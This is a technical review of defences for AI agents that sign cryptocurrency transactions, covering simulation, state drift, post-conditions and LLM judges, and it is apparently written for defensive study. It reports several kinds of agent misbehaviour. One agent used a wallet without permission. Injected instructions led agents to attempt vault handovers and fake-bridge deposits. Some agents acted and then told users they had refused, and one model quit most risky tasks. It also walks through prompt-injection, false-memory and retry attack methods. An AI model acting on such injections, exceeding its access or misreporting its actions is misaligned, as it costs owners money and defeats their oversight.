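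A simulation also depends on accurate data. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs* points out that wallets get the blockchain's state from a handful of companies and cannot check what they receive, so a compromised supplier could cause a false preview.

The third check uses a second model to compare the proposed transaction with the owner's request. It can flag a payment to someone the owner never mentioned, or a large swap with no minimum output. But it may not be able to distinguish a fake exchange from a real one if the calls look the same.

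Some tools combine these checks. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) gave language models a simulation of each transaction, blacklists, and the code of the website that requested it. The system caught 89% of phishing transactions, but only 22% without the website and blacklist data. Both rates are rough because the test had just 12 phishing transactions and two harmless ones. Still, the gap suggests that agents that call contracts directly may miss more phishing, because they have no website to examine.

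### A reviewer that trusted the simulation

In September 2026, Ghosh published a comparison of these checks on 260 scripted scenarios, which cover 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless activity, with ten versions of each. Each scenario combines a legitimate task, the transactions that a possibly misled agent proposes, and an attacker's actions before, during or after those transactions. They run on a small test blockchain with five honest trading pools and several hostile contracts, and the agent's wallet holds about $1.85 million.

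Ghosh measured harm from balances, counting a scenario as harmful if, with no defence, more than $1 went to an attacker or was lost for good, or if the wallet lost ownership of a vault. By this definition, 140 scenarios were harmful. The definition doesn't depend on any check's rules, so a check earned no credit just for enforcing its own policy.

Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the second model on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. It reviewed them once with only the task and the decoded calls, and once with the simulated effects as well. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks both times, but not the same ones:

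| | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake pools refused | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pools replaced after the check, refused | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Swaps open to price manipulation, refused | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Fake bridges refused | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless scenarios approved | 85% | 98% |

The simulation helped the model catch four more fake pools and approve more harmless activity. It also led the model to miss four attacks it had stopped without it, three of which involved a pool whose logic the attacker could replace. The model approved that pool in all five cases with the simulation, up from two without it. The simulation accurately showed what the pool's original, harmless logic would do, but the attacker replaced that logic before the transaction ran.

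Five versions are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the result makes sense because a clean simulation is evidence that a pool is honest at that moment.

### How often the chain changes

State drift is a form of what programmers call a time of check to time of use problem, which *TxT* (2023) had already described for Ethereum transactions. On a blockchain, an attacker can cause the change deliberately, because pending transactions are usually public and the attacker can see what an agent is about to do and act first. For this reason, Algithami advises agents to treat the public queue as hostile.

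Thieves already use state drift. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a victim who lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895, on a phishing site. The wallet's preview showed a tiny payment to the victim. The site then changed the contract, the victim signed about 30 seconds later, and the transaction emptied the wallet. A second simulation just before signing would probably have revealed the theft, but not if the thief had waited for the signature before changing the contract.

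Drift is common, and most of it is innocent. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) reran real transactions from September 2025 on states up to 20 blocks older. The estimated gas changed for 13.9% of the transactions on Ethereum and 46.0% on Base, a faster blockchain built on top of Ethereum. They also compared the values that transactions with financial contracts wrote to storage. On Ethereum, an average of 68% of these values matched the originals when the rerun used the state at the start of the same block, and 52% when it used a state five blocks (about a minute) older.

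Heimbach and Babel did not measure whether anyone lost money, and many of these differences are probably small price movements. But a wallet that accepted only the exact simulated result would cancel many legitimate trades.

### From a preview to an enforced limit

A post-condition is a requirement that the blockchain checks when a transaction executes. If the result doesn't meet it, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction and the caller pays only for gas. The minimum output in a Uniswap swap is a familiar example, but it protects only one token in one trade, and a misled agent may set it to zero.

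A minimum can also be too low because the quote behind it was bad. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 2.5 million DAI, so the price is 2,500 DAI per ether. Many pools set prices by keeping the product of their two balances constant. If an agent pays in 250,000 DAI, then ignoring fees it receives:

1,000 − (1,000 × 2,500,000 ÷ 2,750,000) ≈ 90.9 ether

Suppose a trade would return 100 ether at the starting price, but its size moves the price and lowers the quote to about 91 ether. A minimum set 1% below that quote would be about 90 ether, so the trade would go through at a 9% loss. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models often made this mistake when turning requests into trades. From 75 requests with ordinary prompts, each setup produced 14 to 19 trades that moved the price by more than 5%. Software that added a price-impact limit wherever one was missing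 prevented all of these trades, but it did not tighten limits that the model had set too loosely.

Ghosh's system, Proof-Gated Signing, checks the preview against the owner's policy and then turns it into post-conditions. It needs a wallet that is itself a smart contract, and a separate program, the guard, that holds the signing key. The guard handles each proposed transaction in five steps:

1. Simulate the transaction and record the changes in balances, approvals, payments and ownership.
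2. Refuse if it breaks a fixed rule, for example by paying a personal address that isn't on the owner's list or leaving an approval with an untrusted contract.
3. Ask a solver whether the simulated result could break the owner's loss limits at any prices within 0.5% of the reference prices. If so, refuse.
4. Set limits for the real transaction. No more may leave the wallet than in the simulation, and at least 99% of the simulated receipts must arrive. Ask the solver whether any result within these limits could break the policy. If so, remove the 1% leeway and try again, and refuse if that fails too.
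5. Sign the transaction with the limits attached. The wallet makes the calls, measures the results, and cancels everything if any limit fails.

The calls and the test in step 5 happen in the same transaction, so nobody can change the blockchain between them. Ghosh proves that every completed transaction stays within the loss limits, even if the chain changed after the simulation.

In the running example, suppose ether costs $2,500 and the simulation shows 0.0398 ether arriving for 100 DAI. The wallet will require at least 0.0394 ether. If another trader moves the price and the exchange pays only 0.038, the wallet cancels the swap. It would also cancel if a data supplier had invented the 0.0398 figure and the exchange paid less than the minimum. A false simulation could still get a transaction past some of the fixed rules in step 2, because the wallet doesn't recheck them all.

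The strength of the guarantee depends on how much loss the policy allows. In Ghosh's tests, a transaction could lose up to 3% of the value leaving the wallet plus $25. The extra $25 is trivial for a wallet holding $1.85 million, but in a 100 DAI swap it would let through an exchange that openly paid out only $75 worth of ether. The owner of a small wallet would need a much lower limit.

### What the limits stopped

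The table shows the results for all 260 scenarios. "Simulation alone" includes the fixed rules and the solver's check, but no post-conditions.

| Defence | Attacks prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total taken or lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation alone | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

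State drift, where the attacker changes something after the check, explains most of the difference. Simulation alone missed all 50 of these scenarios, and the allowlist missed 40 because they used contracts on the list. Under Proof-Gated Signing, no attacker profited in any of the 50. The wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions. In the other 10, the attacker read the limits in the pending transaction and looked for a way to profit within them, but trading fees made every attempt unprofitable. With no defence, the same attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time. With different pools or trade sizes, such an attacker might be able to take up to about 1% of what the wallet expects to receive.

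Limits on the wallet's own balance don't stop every drift attack. In ten of them, the agent paid a bill in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee after the check. The wallet sent exactly the amount in the simulation, but the recipient got only 10% to 70% of it. The system caught these attacks because it also tests how much the recipient receives. Without that test, it prevented 86.4% of the attacks overall.

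The nine attacks it failed to prevent were all slow drains, in which a dishonest exchange kept about 1.8% of each swap, within the 3% allowance. A separate limit of $5,000 on total losses per session eventually stopped the swaps, after the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 with no defence. Because the limit applies to each session separately, an attacker who can wait for a new session can start again.

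The allowlist stopped every slow drain, because the dishonest exchange wasn't on it. Requiring both checks would have prevented all 140 attacks while allowing 100 of the 120 harmless scenarios. But a slow drain through a listed exchange would pass both checks.

The guard refused three harmless scenarios, all of them swaps of more than about $100,000 in a shallow pool. A $100,000 swap that returns $97,600 loses 2.4%, which the policy allows. But if the token sold is worth 0.5% more than its reference price and the token bought is worth 0.5% less, the loss is $3,388, which exceeds the limit of about $3,040. The session limit can also block harmless activity, since ordinary fees count towards it. When Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through, and the session limit blocked nine of the other 17.

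The checks added a median of about 41,000 gas, roughly what two plain transfers use, and the guard typically took less than a fifth of a second to run. The extra gas and delay would be acceptable on almost any trade large enough to be worth protecting.

The 93.6% rate is weak evidence of how the system would do against real thieves. Ghosh, the only author, designed both the guard and the attacks, and the contracts are much simpler than real ones. Every attack the guard missed was a slow drain, so the overall rate depends on the share of slow drains in the test. If they had made up half the attacks instead of one in fourteen, the rate would have been 55%. A complete rerun gave identical results, which shows that the software is consistent but doesn't address any of these problems.

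The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the mix of attacks, but it holds only if the reference prices are right and the tokens report balances truthfully. It doesn't cover messages signed outside a transaction, which some tokens accept as approvals. The system also rejects any transaction involving a token it has no price for. This would keep an agent away from most newly created scam tokens, because it would block nearly all new tokens.

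The agent must also be unable to sign transactions without going through the guard. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model used a wallet without permission to pay fees on a test network. The tokens were almost worthless, but the case shows that an agent may use any key it can reach.

### Agents under attack

Ghosh also let two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, operate the wallet themselves. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions, for a total of 20 episodes. The threat is realistic, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

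The models resisted the injection in eight of the 12 episodes that had one. Both ignored a forged invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool. Neither paid a fee the attacker had planted in a price quote, though Haiku avoided it by abandoning the task. Opus also refused to claim a fake giveaway or hand over ownership of the vault. Haiku tried to do both, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the attempts.

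In the remaining two episodes, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens to another blockchain. The attacker had put it in the documentation, where a real one might appear. The guard refused the deposit because money left the wallet and nothing came back. But a deposit to a real bridge looks the same on the first blockchain, and simulation can't show whether the tokens will arrive on the second, so the guard would refuse a real bridge too unless the owner had approved it in advance.

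Both models come from one company, and Ghosh had told them they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more careful. The independent study *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) used older models but many more cases. It covered four models and 135 multi-step tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes. Injected instructions almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false entries in its memory of past tasks succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the models to ask for confirmation before acting greatly reduced the success of ordinary injections but did much less against false memories.

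An outside guard is useful here because its checks don't depend on what misled the agent. If a false memory changes the recipient of a payment, the guard still blocks payment to an address that isn't on the list. It would not stop every attack in that study, though, because some changed how the agent voted in an organisation's decisions, and a vote can leave every balance in the wallet unchanged.

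### Screening in real wallets

Simulation has the same weakness in wallets that millions of people use. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 popular browser extensions that manage wallets or check transactions. Ten offered simulations, and in all ten, the preview could turn out wrong if another transaction executed first. Hu and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of simulators. Two, MetaMask and Rabby, also showed previews for contracts that could behave differently in a simulation than on the real blockchain. Both stopped showing those previews after the researchers reported the problem.

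Warnings were unreliable too. Of the 39 extensions, 29 failed to warn about some approvals, and 20 of them warned about one kind of unlimited approval but not another with the same effect. The developers have since fixed 26 of the problems the researchers reported, so current versions may do better. An agent can avoid this weakness by reading the resulting permissions from the blockchain instead of trying to recognise every function that grants them.

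Some companies now use language models to screen live transactions. Blockaid, whose customers include MetaMask and Coinbase, describes a two-stage system in *Building a Harness That Lets an LLM Explore the Blockchain*. A fast conventional classifier scores every transaction, and an agent investigates only those above a risk threshold. In one case, the classifier flagged a withdrawal of about $994,000 as a possible theft. The agent traced the payment, checked who controlled the contracts, and found that a lender was taking back its own money.

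Blockaid reports scanning more than 6.3 billion transactions since 2025 and blocking 585 million attacks, or about 9%. It doesn't report how many attacks it missed or how many of the blocked transactions were harmless, so these figures don't show how much a caller should trust a clean result. A thief could also look for malicious transactions that the classifier gives a low score, because the agent never investigates those.

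## Deciding when to call, when to refuse and how much to risk

An agent has to act on checks that are sometimes wrong. The cost of these errors depends on how many proposed transactions are harmful and how much money each one puts at risk.

### One judge and 1,000 transactions

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 transactions, of which 20 (2%) are harmful, and a language model approves or refuses each one. The model performs as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Ghosh's test without a simulation, refusing 58.3% of harmful transactions and approving 85% of benign ones.

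| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Benign | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |

About 1% of the approved transactions are harmful, half the original share. The judge also refuses 12 or 13 harmless transactions for every attack it stops.

Suppose each attack takes everything exposed to it. With $10,000 exposed each time, the missed attacks (8.3 before rounding) cost about $83,000. If the wallet caps exposure at $500 each time, they cost about $4,200. With the cap and no judge, all 20 attacks would succeed but take only $10,000 in total, so in this example the cap reduces losses far more than the judge does. However, the cap forces the agent to split a larger trade into parts and pay gas on each.

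The 58.3% comes from 35 attacks stopped out of 60. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 70%, which would mean 6 to 11 missed attacks out of 20.

### When the gain justifies the risk

Let *p* be the probability that an approved call is harmful, *L* the amount exposed and *G* the gain if the call is honest. On average the call is worth:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

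The agent should call only if the expected gain, (1 − *p*) × *G*, exceeds the probability of harm, *p*, times the exposed amount. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer, given the penalties for errors and refusals.

In the running example, the agent wants to swap 100 DAI for ether on an unfamiliar exchange. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss is about $1. Because the agent could buy ether elsewhere, the gain is only the difference between this offer and the best one from an exchange it already trusts. If the unfamiliar exchange pays 0.5% more, the gain is 50 cents and the agent should refuse. With an unlimited approval and 10,000 DAI in the wallet, the expected loss is $100, as much as the whole trade.

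An unusually good price should also make the agent more suspicious, because anyone building a trap can advertise a good price. The table shows how the required gain grows with the share of harmful transactions when the judge stays the same.

| Harmful among proposed | Harmful among approved | Smallest gain that justifies risking $100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $0.05 |
| 2% | 1% | $1 |
| 10% | 5% | $5 |
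| 50% | 33% | $49 |

The last row is close to the share of scam tokens once found on Uniswap. Even if this judge approved such a token, an agent would need to expect a profit of nearly 50% to justify buying it.

The same arithmetic shows whether the judge is worth using at all. The judge stops 11.7 attacks and refuses 147 honest transactions, so using it saves money if the gain from an honest transaction is less than about 8% of the amount exposed. The gain from most swaps is much smaller.

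The rule treats a loss of $10,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of $1,000, so an owner who could not afford to lose the whole wallet should use a stricter one. The rule also depends on *p*, which is always a guess. The agent has much more control over *L*, because it can approve exact amounts, keep little money in the wallet and attach post-conditions, so it makes sense to limit the possible loss first and then ask whether the gain is worth it.

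### An attacker who tries again

A thief whose transaction is refused can propose another. If each attempt has a 41.7% chance of getting past the judge, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.583⁵ ≈ 0.93

But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the judge is much better at stopping some attacks than others. Ghosh's test had 60 attacks, five of each of 12 kinds. The judge stopped all 25 attacks from five of the kinds, including hidden transfers and requests to hand over a vault. It stopped none of the 15 that used fake bridges, slow drains or a token whose owner raised the fee on sales after the check. It stopped 10 of the remaining 20.

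If these small samples are representative, a thief's chance of success depends on how correlated the attempts are. A thief who picks one kind of attack at random and repeats it five times succeeds about 56% of the time, because repeating an attack that the judge always stops doesn't help. A thief who tries five different kinds succeeds about 96% of the time. One who knows the judge's weaknesses uses a fake bridge and succeeds on the first attempt.

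Tests of prompt injection show that attackers succeed more often when they can retry. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower because the attempts were correlated, but an attacker with 100 attempts was still 13 times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one.

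An agent should therefore remember what it has refused. In the example, a refused transaction has a 7% chance of being harmful. If the same source then suggests a replacement, the agent should initially put the replacement's chance of being harmful at about 7% instead of 2%. The judge's approval would lower that chance only to 3.7%, even if its two decisions were independent.

A wallet needs a cap on total spending as well as on each transaction. Five successful attacks at $500 each take $2,500, and a thief can use a new address every time. A daily limit for the whole wallet restricts the loss even if the agent doesn't recognise that the attacks are related.

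### Asking a second model

Chainlink Labs' *AI Smart Contract Audit Firewall* is a template for checking a transaction with two language models. It first fetches the code of the token and of the contract that will handle it, and refuses the transaction if either has no verified source. Each model then looks for four dangers: hidden fees, an owner who can drain funds or change critical settings, risky calls to other contracts, and dormant code that activates later. The template refuses the transaction if either model reports a danger. It sends the transaction to a person if the models disagree on what to do, or if either recommends review or reports confidence below 0.7.

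Refusing when either model objects is a sensible way to catch more attacks, but it also adds up both models' false alarms. Suppose both are as good as the judge in the example. If *m* is each model's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss an attack is:

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The correlation is 0 when the models err independently and 1 when they always err together. Replacing *m* with the pass rate in the same formula gives the share of honest transactions that both models approve.

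| Judges | Attacks missed, of 20 | Honest transactions refused, of 980 | Harmful among approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 8.3 | 147 | 1.0% |
| Two, independent errors | 3.5 | 272 | 0.5% |
| Two, correlation of 0.39 | 5.4 | 223 | 0.7% |

The 0.39 is the average correlation between two models' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *r* are equivalent to *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent ones, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

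Using better models may not remove these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

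*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written separately failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar in programs written by models. Combining three or five of these programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors, and less than 30% as much when one model had written them all.

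A majority vote can also overrule the only judge that notices that code is unsafe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. An agent deciding whether to call untrusted code should give one specific, checkable objection more weight than 14 approvals.

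Evidence from smart contracts suggests that extra reviewers catch more flaws. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, eight agents together found the flaws behind 18 of 22 recent thefts (82%), more than any single agent found, because five of the flaws were each found by only one agent. But an agent that used all eight would also have to deal with eight sets of false alarms, which the study did not count. The four flaws that every agent missed included a race to initialise a proxy and the misuse of a treasury's approvals.

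The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's answer. Chainlink calls its two models independent, but gives the second model the first one's results as context. If that leads the second to agree, the template receives neither a new warning nor a disagreement. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. Slither's report had a similar effect on the models that Susan and colleagues tested.

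Song's main experiment used 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that had produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Using two different models did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

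Running the same model again is more useful for sorting warnings than for finding new flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the models' findings that matched a known flaw appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14% of their other warnings. Some of those other warnings may have been correct, because the test compared the models with a code scanner that Snyk itself sells.

### What a confidence score means

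The template's cut-off of 0.7 assumes that a model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance that an attempt at a coding task would succeed. After reviewing the finished work, agents using Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, but only 22% of the attempts succeeded. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, so a cut-off of 0.7 would have accepted most of the failed attempts.

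Models also overrate the security of code. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write programs and then estimate whether they were secure. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 38.3% of all the programs were insecure even though the model had given them a score of at least 0.8. These figures probably overstate the danger for a caller, because the study counted programs as insecure if they didn't work. Two of the models were also small or old, and all three were judging their own code.

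When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking that the work was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. False agreement fell too. In 87% of cases, three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A wallet's judge should therefore look for ways the call could lose the caller's money. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new prompt seemed to lower every estimate by about the same amount, without making the model better at telling good work from bad.

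*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that scores that are too high can still rank cases usefully. An owner can turn the scores into probabilities by recording how often calls with each score prove harmful. If 4 of the last 100 calls that the judge rated 90% safe were harmful, the agent should use 4% for *p*, not 10%. The record becomes unreliable when thieves learn to write code that the judge rates 90% safe.

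### Getting an agent to refuse

Recognizing that a call is too risky helps only if the agent then declines to make it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair, but should refuse or ask for clarification on the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs.

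The agents were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only retrieved information. When the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had seen it in a tool's output before 74% of the failures. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and were stopped only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the cases that called for restraint, an agent acted and then told the user it had refused. An owner should therefore check the blockchain to see what the agent did instead of relying on its report.

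Agents act more safely when they are told clearly when to quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks. Telling an agent that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that it could quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, but it quit 72% of the tasks. That may be reasonable when every task is risky, but the experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

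The program that guards the wallet should refuse any transaction the judge has not approved, including when the judge times out, returns an unreadable answer or cannot get the code. The agent can then look for a safer way to do the task, such as a smaller trade or a known exchange. It should ask the owner only when enough money is at stake, because an owner who reviewed all 159 refusals in the example would find that more than nine in ten were false alarms.

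### Testing a judge before relying on it

A useful test starts with thefts that happened after every model involved was released, so that the models could not have seen them in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* also required a confirmed loss on a real blockchain and an attack that researchers could reproduce. To test agents that call contracts, researchers should also specify a transaction in each case, and a simulation can determine whether that call is safe.

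Each harmful case needs a safe counterpart that is as similar as possible, such as a corrected version of the same contract. Susan and colleagues built their contract pairs this way, and AgentAbstain shows how to score them. A judge gets credit only if it refuses the harmful call and approves the safe one, so a judge that always refuses scores zero. The test should also include popular contracts that the agent is likely to use. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found safe samples of ordinary code that every model flagged, and adding more judges would not have prevented these false alarms.

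The share of attacks in the test doesn't need to match the real rate. If attacks make up 2% of real transactions, a test with 300 attacks would need 14,700 safe cases to match that. It is easier to measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate the result for several base rates, as in the table above. The safe cases must still resemble the agent's real work, because no calculation can correct for unrepresentative cases.

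Code with honest mistakes and code with deliberate traps need separate scores. The traps should include contracts used to rob real callers and new ones written by people who have studied the judge. These testers should get a fixed number of attempts, and the report should give their success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. They should work on a private copy of the blockchain, where their traps can't hurt anyone.

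Testers should report misses by type. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) found four classes of flaw, including faulty business logic, that all three models it tested consistently missed. It also shows why testers should record the reason for each refusal. With one of the prompts, whenever Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target flaw, it reported some other problem. A test that counted any warning as a success would have counted all of those misses as successes.

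Each type of attack also needs enough test cases. A judge that misses 45% of one kind of attack would still stop five in a row about once in 20 tries, so Ghosh's perfect scores on five attacks prove little. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more by the same standard would require the judge to stop about 300 attacks of that kind in a row. If 300 recent examples aren't available, the owner should set the exposure limit as if the judge might miss the next attack.
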